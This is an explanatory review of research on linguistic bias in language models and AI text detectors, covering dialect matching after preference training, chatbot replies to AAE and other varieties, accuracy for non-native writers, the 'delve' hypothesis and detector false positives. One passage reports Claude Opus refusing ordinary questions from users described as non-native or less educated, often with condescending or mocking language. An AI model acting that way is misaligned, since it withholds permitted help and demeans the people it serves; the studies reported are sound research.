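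All of these models are now old. The three that Kondapally and colleagues found to be biased against AAE are slightly newer, and all had been trained to be helpful and harmless. The most detailed recent evidence comes from Kou and colleagues, who tested ten series of open models at every released stage, along with newer models such as Qwen3.5.

### What training changes beneath the replies

Kou and colleagues wrote 287 requests in standard American English and rewrote each in other varieties. In one rewritten request, a user asking for tips after a budget cut at work says their sister "keep dragging me to the movies". The researchers measured how much the replies picked up features of the user's variety, ignoring phrases copied from the request. A score of 1 means the replies to the two versions differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they didn't differ.

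OLMo-2-7B scored 0.17 for British spelling as a base model, 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after DPO. For AAE, it scored only 0.02 as a base model and almost zero after supervised fine-tuning. So preference training can't be the main reason this model doesn't answer in AAE, because it hardly ever did so before that training.

The replies could still hide unequal treatment. Two models might both answer everyone in standard English even though training had pushed one of them much harder away from AAE. To check for this, the researchers made two versions of the same reply, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, and calculated how much DPO had changed the probability of each. They did this for the dialect request and again for the standard one:

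matching bonus = (change in favor of the dialect reply after a dialect request) − (change in favor of the dialect reply after a standard request)

A positive number means that DPO encouraged the model to match the user. For AAE, the number was negative in nine of the ten series, meaning that DPO favored the AAE reply less when users wrote in AAE than when they wrote in standard English.

For OLMo-2-7B, the matching bonus for AAE was −0.018 natural-log units per token. Over a 100-token reply, that totals −1.8, which would multiply the odds of the AAE reply by about 0.17. Those odds were already tiny, so users would never notice the difference, but it shows that training was pushing against AAE replies.

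DPO generally didn't push models away from matching British or Australian spelling in this way. After adjusting for reply length and for how likely each reply was before DPO, Kou and colleagues found that DPO favored matching these spellings over matching AAE and Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) in all ten series.

Without the adjustment, the result for one of the largest models, OLMo-2-32B, is reversed. The analysis that the researchers had planned in advance was also less clear. It pointed the same way in nine series but was statistically significant in only two. DPO may also have treated British spelling and AAE differently because British spelling changes a few letters while AAE also changes grammar, rather than because British English has more prestige. Singlish particles are single words, so comparing them with British spelling reduces this problem, and DPO still had opposite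 effects on the two in seven series.

This inequality probably began before preference training. Supervised fine-tuning favored the same varieties, and the base versions of OLMo-2-7B already picked up features of high-prestige varieties more than features of stigmatized ones. The inequality also didn't require human raters. According to Ryan and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied the preferences for Tülu 2 and Zephyr, and DPO had the same effect on AAE in those models as in most of the others.

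### How chatbots reply to dialect speakers

In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English and counted how many of each variety's distinctive features appeared in the replies.

| Variety of the message | Features in replies, as a share of those in messages |
|---|---|
| Standard American | 78% |
| Standard British | 72% |
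| Indian | 16% |
| Nigerian | 13% |
| Kenyan | 10% |
| Irish | 4% |
| AAE, Scottish, Singaporean | 3% each |
| Jamaican | 2% |

The top two figures aren't quite comparable with the rest, because most of the American and British features GPT-3.5 kept are correct in both standard varieties. One example is the "-s" in "that helps", which the model would probably have used whoever was asking. Many of the dialect features it kept were words it repeated from the message, such as *nyama choma*, a Kenyan dish.

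A reply in standard English can still serve the user well, so Fleisig and colleagues also asked native speakers of each variety to rate the replies. The raters found replies to the other eight varieties worse than replies to the two standard ones, by 19% for stereotyping, 25% for demeaning content, 15% for condescension and 9% for failing to understand the message.

However, the messages were different kinds of writing. The American and British ones were Reddit posts, the Singaporean ones were text messages, and many of the others were personal letters. A letter about family may get a warmer or more patronizing reply than a Reddit post, whatever its dialect. Speakers of each variety also rated only replies to that variety, and some groups may be stricter than others.

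Imitating a user's dialect can make a chatbot's replies worse. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to match the style of the message, its replies showed less understanding and more stereotyping. When GPT-4 imitated the message, it did better than GPT-3.5 on understanding and friendliness, but its stereotyping was 18% worse.

Newer chatbots still mostly answer AAE in standard English. Kou and colleagues tested five commercial chatbots, and none scored above 0.009 for adopting AAE features. The same chatbots scored between 0.09 and 0.21 for British spelling and between 0.12 and 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin, and at least one often answers Pidgin in Pidgin. So they don't treat all stigmatized varieties alike. This might be because Nigerian Pidgin differs more from standard English than AAE does, so a chatbot treats it more like another language.

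Open models can write AAE features when asked. When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo-2-7B to use the user's variety, it used these features 57% as often as real AAE texts do, compared with about 1% as often when they didn't ask. But the number of features doesn't measure whether the text sounds natural or respectful.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found a similar contrast in recent Gemini and GPT models, which could recognize AAE patterns but overwhelmingly replied in mainstream American English when the prompt didn't mention dialect. A version of Gemini Flash that reasons before answering used fewer AAE features than the version that doesn't, yet people slightly preferred its replies. This is another sign that matching a user's dialect is separate from giving a good answer.

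### Do non-native writers get worse answers?

The studies so far concern dialects. The most direct evidence on L2 English comes from *Native Design Bias* (2024), for which Reusens, Borchert and colleagues collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers around the world. They showed each person a task and the answer it should lead to, then had them write the missing part of the prompt.

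On tasks with one right answer, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and the Chinese model Qwen1.5 7B were significantly more accurate with native speakers' prompts, but only by about a percentage point or less. GPT-4o, for example, got 94% right for native speakers and 93% for non-native speakers. GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku showed no significant difference.

In one task, the models rated how positive a writer meant a food review to be. All five models were more accurate for non-native speakers than for native speakers. GPT-4o got 84% right for non-native speakers and 77% for native speakers. When it misjudged a native speaker's review, it usually rated the review as more positive than the writer intended. Non-native speakers may have stated their opinions more plainly, or the two groups may have had different habits of politeness.

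On tasks that required a longer text, such as an article, the models again did slightly better for non-native speakers. But the researchers measured how closely each reply resembled the model's reply to the original prompt, and a good reply can differ from that one.

Everyone in the study had high-school- or university-level English, and the researchers removed prompts by people who had misunderstood the task. The results suggest that fluent L2 writers lose little accuracy, but they provide little evidence about beginners.

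Labeling the writer as a native or non-native speaker had more effect than the writing itself. When the label was correct, all five models became significantly more accurate for native speakers on the tasks with one right answer. When the researchers deliberately gave the wrong label, only GPT-4o and Qwen still did significantly better for native speakers. So the label caused at least part of the gap.

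Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question and compared the answers with those the models gave without one. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all significantly less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described a non-native speaker. On science questions, the differences were smaller, and GPT-4's weren't significant. Accuracy fell most for users described as both non-native speakers and less educated.

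Claude Opus also refused to answer these users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused them no more often than anyone else. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and in fewer than 1% of those to highly educated users. Some refusals mimicked broken English. Others described a question as too technical for someone from a small village, although Claude answered the same question correctly for other users.

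This is a serious fault, but the questions were in standard English, so the study shows how the models reacted to a description of a person, not to L2 writing. A language model wrote many of the biographies, and the researchers acknowledge that these were caricatures. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, although a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may build up a similar description of its user.

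### Learner errors and stereotypes

*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* tested the effect of the writing alone, telling the models nothing about the user. The researchers added wrong articles, prepositions, verb forms and spellings to several tests of social bias, then gave the altered tests to five open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They varied the share of words with errors from 5% to 30%, compared with 10% to 20% in typical learner writing.

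In one of these tests, a model has to work out who a pronoun refers to. For example, in "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him", "him" must be the housekeeper. A model that relies on stereotypes may choose the carpenter. The test measures bias as the difference in accuracy between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that go against them.

With errors in 20% of the words, the accuracy gap between sentences that fit stereotypes and those that didn't grew by 2.6 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model. For the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell from 96.7% to 93.8% on the sentences that fit stereotypes, and from 90.0% to 83.3% on those that didn't. The models seem to have relied on the stereotype when errors made a sentence harder to understand. Wrong prepositions had the largest effect, which fits this explanation, because prepositions often carry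 part of a sentence's meaning.

The errors also increased gender stereotyping on a question-answering test, though less consistently. The effects on racial and religious stereotyping were weaker, and in some models the stereotyping decreased. Errors in the general instructions mostly had no effect, so the problem arises mainly when the text the model has to interpret contains errors.

The researchers then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on a similar pronoun task, one with clean sentences and one with learner errors. The copy trained on errors no longer became more biased on the question-answering test as errors increased, and its bias rose less on the pronoun test. The copy trained on clean sentences didn't improve in this way, so the improvement came from the errors in the training data, not just from extra training. The researchers tried this on only one model, and the benefit didn't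 carry over to a general knowledge test.

These stereotypes were about the people in the questions, not the person asking. A mistake in English harms L2 writers by making a wrong or biased answer more likely. The size of that risk in ordinary use is unclear, because the errors were artificial and the models had to choose between two fixed answers.

### Which harms could come from pretraining alone?

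Pretraining alone could account for covert stereotypes about AAE. Hofmann and colleagues found them in GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, none of which had been trained on human feedback. They trace the stereotypes to web text, which includes parodies of AAE. Preference training may fail to remove them because its data rarely trains a model to treat AAE and standard English alike.

Misunderstandings could also come from pretraining. A model trained on little Jamaican English or learner English will probably interpret it less accurately, and the pronoun test shows how that can lead to stereotyped answers.

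A regular habit of refusing questions, by contrast, must come mainly from later training, because a base model just continues a text. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may teach a model to withhold answers from users it might mislead, but they tested only finished models, so they couldn't check this. Pretraining may have taught the models to treat foreign users as unable to understand, and later training may have taught them to respond by refusing.

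### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

Raters could also affect chatbots through their own English. The word "delve" suddenly became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT came out, and many readers began to treat it as a sign of AI writing. Alex Hern suggested an explanation in a 2024 *Guardian* newsletter, *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. He noted that "delve" is more common in Nigerian business English than in British or American English, and that AI companies hire workers in Africa to give feedback. If those workers preferred answers that sounded like their own formal English, the chatbot would have learned to write that way.

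This would be the reverse of the penalties described so far, because a group of raters whose English has little prestige would have set the style for everyone. The hypothesis can be true only if African raters supplied a meaningful share of the preference data and chose answers with "delve" more often than other raters did.

Little public evidence supports the first condition. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers had labeled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, but they did this for a safety filter and were not choosing the better of two answers. In OpenAI's survey of InstructGPT's raters, one of the 18 people who gave a nationality was Zimbabwean, and none was Nigerian or Kenyan. The raters for later models may have been very different.

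A small group could still have had an effect. Suppose African raters supplied 20% of the choices and picked the answer with "delve" 60% of the time, while everyone else picked it half the time. That answer would get 52% of all choices, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.08 points. Under the formula for reinforcement learning with a β of 0.1, this gap would multiply the odds of the "delve" answer by about 2.2. With a β of 0.05, it would multiply them by about 5.

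In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2025), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward identified 21 words whose rise in scientific abstracts was probably due to AI, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". They found no evidence that the training text or the design of the models explained why models overuse these words. Their comparison of models was consistent with human feedback playing a role. However, participants in an experiment seemed to react differently to "delve" than to the other words, possibly because it was already well known as an AI word.

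Their second study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), gives stronger evidence. Juzek and Ward identified words that Meta's Llama seemed to overuse because of preference training, then asked people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. People systematically preferred the versions with them, so it is plausible that raters' choices caused the overuse. But if people in general like these words in a polished answer, African English isn't needed to explain the overuse.

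Fleisig and colleagues' results also count slightly against a broad African influence. When GPT-3.5 added distinctive features that weren't in a message, they were always from standard American or British English, never from Nigerian or Kenyan English. But the researchers looked for only ten features of each variety, and greater use of formal words such as "delve" could have spread without those features.

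The Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' offers another explanation in his 2025 essay *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me.* He says people told him his writing sounded like a machine's, and he traces his style to Kenyan schools, where teachers and examiners rewarded a rich vocabulary and carefully structured essays. That schooling grew out of the formal English of the British Empire. If ChatGPT learned from a lot of similar formal writing, the two styles could resemble each other even without Kenyan raters.

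His essay is good evidence that the resemblance can harm a writer, but one person's experience can't show where ChatGPT's style came from. Developers could settle much of that question from their own records. If they noted where raters lived, they could check whether raters in Nigeria or Kenya chose answers with "delve" more often than raters elsewhere who saw the same pairs.

Outside researchers could run a similar test by asking Nigerian and American raters to choose between pairs of answers that differ only in words like "delve". They could then train one copy of the same model on each group's choices. If only the copy trained on the Nigerian raters' choices began to overuse "delve", that would support the hypothesis. If both copies did, or if the model already overused the word before preference training, the raters' African English would be an unlikely cause. A model could also have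 picked up the word from example answers, so researchers would need to check who wrote those.

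## How often are non-native writers wrongly flagged as AI?

The best-known estimate is 61%, from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). That is the average share of 91 TOEFL essays that seven widely used detectors, including GPTZero, ZeroGPT and Originality.ai, flagged as machine-written. The same detectors flagged an average of 5% of 88 essays by American eighth graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese education website and were all written by 2020, before ChatGPT came out.

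At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. If the detectors had made their mistakes independently, they would have unanimously flagged only about three essays. A teacher who runs an essay through several detectors therefore can't treat each result as separate evidence.

The samples are small, but a gap of 56 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. The choice of essays is a bigger problem, because the two groups differed in more than first language. The TOEFL essays came from a single website, and their writers may have learned similar phrases and structures while preparing for the same exam. The American writers were younger and answered different questions.

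Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and note that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They ran the tests in March 2023, and companies have since replaced the versions they tested, so the 61% figure doesn't describe the detectors that universities use now.

### Later tests

Researchers have since tested other detectors, mostly on larger samples. Yang Jiang and colleagues (2024), at the testing organization ETS, built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2026) compared English-language learners (ELLs) in American schools with other students. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) made the same comparison and also tested dialects. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested detectors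 on abstracts of research papers.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, and the research group Epoch AI have tested the leading commercial detectors, but neither published results by first language. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* used two of the same detectors and did look for a gap between groups of applicants.

| Study | Human-written texts | Detectors | Result |
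|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | GRE essays by native and non-native speakers | Built by ETS for this exam | No bias against non-native speakers |
| Stowe and colleagues | 41,743 U.S. student essays, 10,664 of them by ELLs | 16, mostly open or from research | 10 significantly more likely to mistake ELL essays for machine text, 2 less likely; most effects small |
| Basu and colleagues, ELLs | 7,996 U.S. student essays, half by ELLs | 4 open | All flagged more ELL essays, by 2 to 8 points |
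| Basu and colleagues, dialects | About 37,000 short messages | The same 4 | All flagged more AAE and Singlish than standard English, one by only a point |
| Pratama | 72 research abstracts, half by non-native authors | GPTZero, ZeroGPT, DetectGPT | Flagged 0%, 14% and 36% for non-native authors; 0%, 19% and 28% for native authors |
| *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* | Applications to a U.S. master's program, 2020–2022 | GPTZero, Pangram | Flagged 0.8% and 0.3% of applicants; no gap found for international applicants |
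| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 texts of six kinds | GPTZero, Pangram, Originality.ai | Flagged 0.7%, 0% and 0.1%; no results by first language |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | GPTZero, Pangram, Originality.ai | Flagged 0%, 0% and 3.8%; no results by first language |

No later test in the table found a gap anywhere near 56 points between L2 and native writers. The size of the gap, and sometimes its direction, depends on the detector, the threshold and the kind of writing.

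### Detectors built for one exam

Jiang and colleagues' detectors identified ChatGPT essays with close to 100% accuracy, and this accuracy did not come from flagging non-native speakers. A detector can therefore work well without being biased against non-native writers, at least under favorable conditions.

Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, explains that exams are well suited to AI detection because the questions are fixed, everyone has the same time, and the organization already has many answers written under supervision. Developers can therefore train a detector on the same kind of essay, by the same kinds of people, as those it will later classify. A university teacher has none of these advantages, and Hao considers accurate detection outside exams an unsolved problem.

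ETS was also testing its own detectors on its own exam, and GRE test takers usually have fairly advanced English. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a general-purpose detector would classify a beginner's homework.

### Students still learning English

The largest comparison of L2 and other writers, by Stowe and colleagues, used essays by students in grades 6 to 12. For each detector, they fitted a regression to estimate how much being an English language learner (ELL) affects the detector's mistakes, controlling for gender, race, family income, essay length and perplexity. Ten of the 16 detectors were significantly more likely to mistake ELL essays for machine text.

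With over 40,000 essays, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so its size is more informative. Three detectors scored ELL essays between 0.14 and 0.18 higher on average than other students' essays, where a higher score means more likely to be machine-written. For the other 13 detectors, the difference was less than 0.05 in either direction.

Stowe and colleagues also calculated how much of each regression's explanatory power came from ELL status, and treated anything above 5% as meaningful. Only four detectors had an effect against ELLs that was both significant and meaningful by this standard: Ghostbuster, ZipPy, and one version each of BiScope and DeTeCtive. For DeTeCtive, ELL status accounted for 79% of the explanatory power, but this is a share of the variation the regression explained, which can be very little.

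Most of these four were poor detectors. Given one machine-written essay and one human essay, a detector that guesses will score the machine essay higher 50% of the time. BiScope ranked the pair correctly 81% of the time and Ghostbuster 67%, but DeTeCtive only 48% and ZipPy 26%. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, was correct 99% of the time, and its average scores for the two groups of students differed by only 0.001. More accurate detectors tended to make mistakes that were less predictable from a student's background and the essay's length and perplexity (a correlation of −0.49 across all the detectors).

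The regression may understate the penalty for ELLs, because it compares essays with equal perplexity. If a detector flags ELL essays because they are more predictable, this adjustment removes part of that penalty. The differences in average scores don't have this problem, and most of them were small too.

Basu and colleagues found a larger gap for the same detector, Desklib, on essays from one of the same collections. Desklib flagged 23% of essays by English language learners and 15% of other students' essays. We calculated these figures by subtracting the reported share of human texts that Desklib correctly recognized from 100%.

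Different thresholds probably explain much of this disagreement. Basu and colleagues left each detector at its default setting. Stowe and colleagues chose thresholds using student essays, and with theirs Desklib flagged only about 2% of the human essays in a preliminary test, which leaves little room for a large gap between groups. At its default setting, Desklib can flag far more students and reveal a gap that the stricter threshold hides.

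The other three detectors that Basu and colleagues tested had gaps of 2 to 6 points, but two of them flagged more than three-quarters of all the students' essays, which makes them unusable in schools regardless of their effect on ELLs.

Some English language learners (ELLs) may be at greater risk than others. Stowe and colleagues found that seven detectors were more likely to flag essays by non-White ELLs, while only one was more likely to flag essays by White ELLs. But there were nearly eight times as many essays by non-White ELLs, so the same gap would be easier to detect in that group. Most detectors were also more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students. Some of these students may be fluent second-language writers whom schools no longer classify as ELLs, but the data don't include first languages.

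Stowe and colleagues also had three experts judge whether essays were written by humans or machines. The experts showed no significant bias against English language learners, but they were right only 45% to 53% of the time, and people who are mostly guessing tend to make mistakes evenly across groups. Each expert read only about 230 to 320 texts, too few to rule out a modest bias.

*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) had better information about language, because it recorded each writer's level of English. It compared nine detectors using 5,138 essays, mostly by learners in Asia. The writer's level of English affected the accuracy of nearly all the detectors. But language models imitating these learners wrote about 92% of the texts in the comparison, so differences in accuracy may mostly reflect machine text that the detectors missed, and they don't show how often the detectors flagged the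 learners themselves. Only 73 of the 2,569 writers were native speakers.

### Dialects

There is less evidence on dialects, and it is mixed. Basu and colleagues tested the four open detectors on tweets in AAE, text messages in Singlish, and short texts in standard American English.

| Detector | Standard American English flagged | AAE flagged | Singlish flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 3% | 29% | 65% |
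| RADAR | 28% | 48% | 75% |
| Desklib | 65% | 80% | 74% |
| ZipPy | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Three of the four detectors flagged far more of the dialect messages, with the largest gaps for E5. But the messages came from different collections and weren't matched pairs, so they also differ in topic and length. Detectors often perform poorly on short texts, as Desklib's 65% for standard English suggests. The researchers work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers an AI detector that they didn't test.

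With student essays, by contrast, most of Stowe and colleagues' detectors were less likely to flag Black students' work than other students'. All four detectors in Basu and colleagues' results also flagged a slightly smaller share of essays by Black students than by White students. Desklib, for example, flagged 13% of Black students' essays and 14% of White students'.

These findings are compatible because a student's race doesn't show which dialect an essay is written in. Many Black students don't speak AAE, and those who do may write school essays in standard English. A detector could penalize AAE tweets and still treat Black students' essays like anyone else's. Testing this would require longer texts in AAE, each with a standard English version on the same subject.

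### Researchers who polish their English with AI

Pratama tested detectors on 72 research abstracts published before ChatGPT came out. Half were by authors at institutions in five English-speaking countries, including Australia and the United States, and half were by authors in countries where most people don't speak English. An author's country is only a rough guide to their first language, and journals may already have corrected some of the English.

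GPTZero didn't flag any of the original abstracts. ZeroGPT flagged seven by native authors and five by non-native authors, and DetectGPT flagged 10 and 13, respectively. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. In each group, 16 abstracts were flagged by at least one of the three detectors.

A gap between native and non-native authors appeared when Pratama asked ChatGPT and Gemini to make the abstracts clearer and easier to read. GPTZero then labeled 25% of the non-native authors' abstracts as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of the native authors'. The correct label would have been partly AI-written, since the authors did the research and wrote the original abstracts.

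This gap is also uncertain. Each group had only 36 abstracts, each counted twice, once for each chatbot, so the 25% and 11% are 18 and eight of 72 versions. The chatbots may also have changed the non-native authors' English more, in which case GPTZero would have been right to detect more AI writing in it. Still, non-native writers have more reason to use AI for editing. A journal that allows AI editing but rejects "AI-written" papers could therefore penalize them more often, even if its detector never flags unedited human writing.

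### Commercial detectors now in use

Independent tests show that the leading commercial detectors rarely flag human writing. Jabarian and Imas collected texts from before 2020, including news articles, blogs, reviews and résumés. At an ordinary threshold, Pangram flagged none of them, Originality.ai about one in 900, and GPTZero about one in 140. An older open detector flagged 95% of the same texts, so a single result for "AI detectors" in general can be very misleading.

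About half of the texts were excerpts from novels, so the overall rates are a weaker guide to other kinds of writing. At a threshold chosen to best separate human and machine texts, GPTZero flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews. In a separate test on texts under 50 words, GPTZero flagged up to 3.3% and Pangram up to 2.5%, depending on the type of text.

The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports Epoch AI's results on blogs, fiction and scientific writing from before ChatGPT. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the 495 human passages, but a detector with a true false positive rate of 0.6% would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none. Originality.ai flagged 19 passages, or 3.8%, compared with 0.1% in Jabarian and Imas's test. A detector's false positive rate can therefore vary widely between tests, even before anyone compares L2 and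 native writers.

The most relevant evidence on L2 writers and current detectors comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (September 2026). It ran recent versions of GPTZero and Pangram on applicants' pre-ChatGPT essays and found no evidence of a higher false positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test.

They report this in a footnote without giving the rates for each group. GPTZero wrongly flagged fewer than 60 applicants, a small number to divide into groups, so the comparison could have missed a modest gap, though not one as large as Liang and colleagues found. The applicants were applying for graduate study in English, so few would have been beginners. GPTZero gave the researchers free access, but they also used Pangram, which had an even lower false-positive rate.

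These low rates count only essays that the detectors labeled as AI-written, and for GPTZero only those labeled with high confidence. If a university had also counted essays that Pangram labeled as a mixture of human and AI writing, it would have wrongly suspected 6% to 12% of applicants, depending on the year.

Companies' own figures can be even lower. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* reports a false positive rate of 0.004% on academic essays, or one in 25,000. In the admissions data, Pangram's detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of applicants, who submitted five essays each. Its false positive rate per essay was therefore at least 0.06%, which is still low but at least 15 times the company's figure.

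Pangram also quotes its competitor Turnitin's reported rate of 0.51% for academic writing. Turnitin sells its detector to universities, and outsiders have had less chance to check it. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work* says the company declined to make the detector available for testing. Turnitin also reported a 4% false positive rate for individual sentences, so it may wrongly highlight sentences even in a paper it doesn't label as AI-written.

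### What a false flag costs

Even a low false positive rate affects many people when a university checks every paper. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do) describes how Vanderbilt University reached this conclusion about Turnitin. Vanderbilt had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year, and Turnitin's stated false positive rate was then about 1%. If students had written all of the papers themselves, about 750 would have been wrongly flagged. Vanderbilt switched the detector off, and several other American universities also stopped using automated detection.

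A student's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with each paper. At Turnitin's more recent false-positive rate of 0.51%, a student who writes 40 papers during a degree has about an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if the errors are independent. If the rate were twice as high for non-native writers, their chance would be about 34%. No independent test shows whether Turnitin has such a gap.

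Olmsted, a student in Bloomberg's report on false cheating accusations, said that Turnitin was used to check her work. Her case shows what a detector's result can lead to, but it isn't evidence of bias against non-native writers. Students accused like this may have to prove that they didn't use AI, which is hard without drafts or a record of the writing.

A false suspicion can harm a writer even without a detector or a formal accusation. In the admissions study, five officers read up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classed as AI-written. They rated each essay's quality and how likely it was to be AI-written, both on six-point scales. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero had classed about a third as human-written.

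The more strongly officers suspected that an essay was written by AI, the lower they rated its quality. This held after the researchers adjusted for a separate measure of quality and for GPTZero's verdict. An essay that seemed "very likely AI" scored more than half a point lower than a similar one that seemed "very likely human". The officers may have noticed flaws that the separate measure missed, so suspicion may not explain the whole difference.

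By 2025, GPTZero classed at least one essay as AI-written for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. Admissions officers who notice this pattern might become more suspicious of international applicants, including non-native writers who wrote every word themselves. The study didn't test whether this happens, and many international applicants are native speakers of English.

Universities still differ in how they use AI detectors. In a 2026 survey reported by Do, 94% of UK undergraduates had used generative AI for assessed work, and 12% had put AI-generated text directly into it, up from 3% in 2024. Universities therefore have a reason to keep using detectors, despite the risk of relying on tools that produce false positives. Some teachers may instead paste an essay into ChatGPT and ask whether AI wrote it, but Hao warns that this produces many false positives and false negatives.

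### Raters who fail a detector check

Detectors could also affect whose judgments train chatbots. They can't check a rater's choice between two answers, but many raters also write prompts, explain their choices or take a written test before being hired. Companies have good reason to check this writing, because a rater who secretly uses a chatbot is passing off its judgment as their own.

There is little public evidence on how often companies screen workers with AI detectors. Jabarian and Imas say detecting AI in very short texts would be useful on gig-work sites, among other places, but they don't report that any site does it. The PRISM researchers tried a detector, so at least one research project has considered such checks, but this doesn't show that data vendors routinely remove people because of them.

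An example with invented rates shows how much such a policy could matter. Suppose a company has 700 native and 300 non-native raters, all of them honest. A detector wrongly flags 1% of the native raters' texts and 5% of the non-native raters' texts. The company checks each rater 12 times and removes anyone whom the detector flags even once. If the errors are independent, the expected numbers who remain are:

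Native raters: 700 × 0.99^12 ≈ 620

Non-native raters: 300 × 0.95^12 ≈ 162

Almost half of the non-native raters lose their work, compared with about 11% of the native raters. The non-native share therefore falls from 30% to about 21%, although nobody cheated and each check seemed fairly accurate.

This could also change the reward model if the two groups prefer different styles of answer. Suppose, as in the earlier pooling example, that native raters choose one style 70% of the time and non-native raters choose it 20% of the time, and that everyone rates the same number of answers. The checks would raise that style's share of all choices from 55% to about 60%, and its lead in reward score from about 0.2 to 0.4 points.

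The effect would be smaller if the detector's errors were correlated. If the detector reacts to a rater's usual way of writing, it will tend to flag the same people repeatedly, and each new check will remove fewer additional people. In the extreme case where all 12 checks flag the same people, 693 native and 285 non-native raters remain, and the non-native share is still 29%.

The admissions data suggest that a detector's errors on different texts by the same person can be close to independent. Pangram wrongly labeled 2.8% of the essays from 2022 as "AI" or "mixed". With five essays per applicant, independent errors would have left about 13% of applicants with at least one flagged essay, and the actual figure was 11.9%. Raters who write many short explanations of the same kind may repeat themselves more than applicants do, so a detector's errors on their texts could be more strongly correlated.

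The effect also depends on the detector's quality. With false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.5% instead of 1% and 5%, the non-native share would fall only to 29% after 12 independent checks. A company that used a weak detector, or removed people for "mixed" results, could lose many more non-native raters. Outsiders would find this hard to notice if the company described only the raters who remained.

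## Why do detectors flag some human writers more than others?

The usual explanation is that people writing in a second language know fewer words, so they rely on common ones. Language models predict common words easily, so the text has low perplexity, which some detectors treat as a sign of AI. There is evidence for each step, but this doesn't explain why some detectors mostly flag fluent native speakers, or why correcting a learner's grammar can make a false flag more likely.

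### Common words and low perplexity

Researchers often measure predictability as the average surprise per token:

H = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and P is the probability that a language model gave each token before seeing it. H is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures rank texts in the same order.

Liang and colleagues found that the 18 TOEFL essays that all seven of their detectors flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the other 73. When they had ChatGPT make the TOEFL essays' word choices sound more like a native speaker's, perplexity rose and the average false positive rate fell from 61% to 12%. When they had it simplify the word choices in American students' essays to resemble a non-native writer's, the false positive rate for those essays rose from 5% to 57%.

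The result for the American essays is weaker than it looks, because ChatGPT had rewritten them and the detectors may have been detecting ChatGPT's writing. That explanation doesn't fit the TOEFL essays, which the detectors flagged less often after a machine had edited them, so word choice must have mattered a great deal.

*Learning to Write Rationally* (Tang and van Hell, 2024) confirmed on a larger scale that learners' English can be unusually predictable. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 11,000 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 first languages and on 400 essays that native speakers had written under similar conditions. The learners' words were more predictable on average. The gap was more than twice as large for low-scoring essays as for high-scoring ones, and predictability varied with first language even among learners at the same level.

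### Errors make a text less predictable

A small vocabulary is only one feature of learner writing. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) compared 450 Czech essays by learners who had studied the language for at least two years with 450 essays of similar length by Czech schoolchildren. The learners' essays were harder for the model to predict, the opposite of the English result.

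| Essays | Average surprise, learners | Average surprise, native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Czech, 450 in each group | 3.48 | 3.19 |
| Czech, 29 in each group, advanced learners and older students | 2.97 | 2.85 (difference not significant) |
| English, the essays from Liang and colleagues' study | 2.50 | 2.99 |

The English figures correspond to perplexities of about 12 and 20, and those in the first row to about 32 and 24.

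Al Ali and colleagues attribute the Czech result mainly to errors. Language models split many words into several tokens. In a correctly spelled word, the first token may be hard to predict, but the rest are usually easy. In a misspelled word, the later tokens are improbable too. So errors make a learner's text less predictable on average, while a small vocabulary makes it more predictable. Czech has many more word endings to get wrong than English, which may be why errors had the larger effect there.

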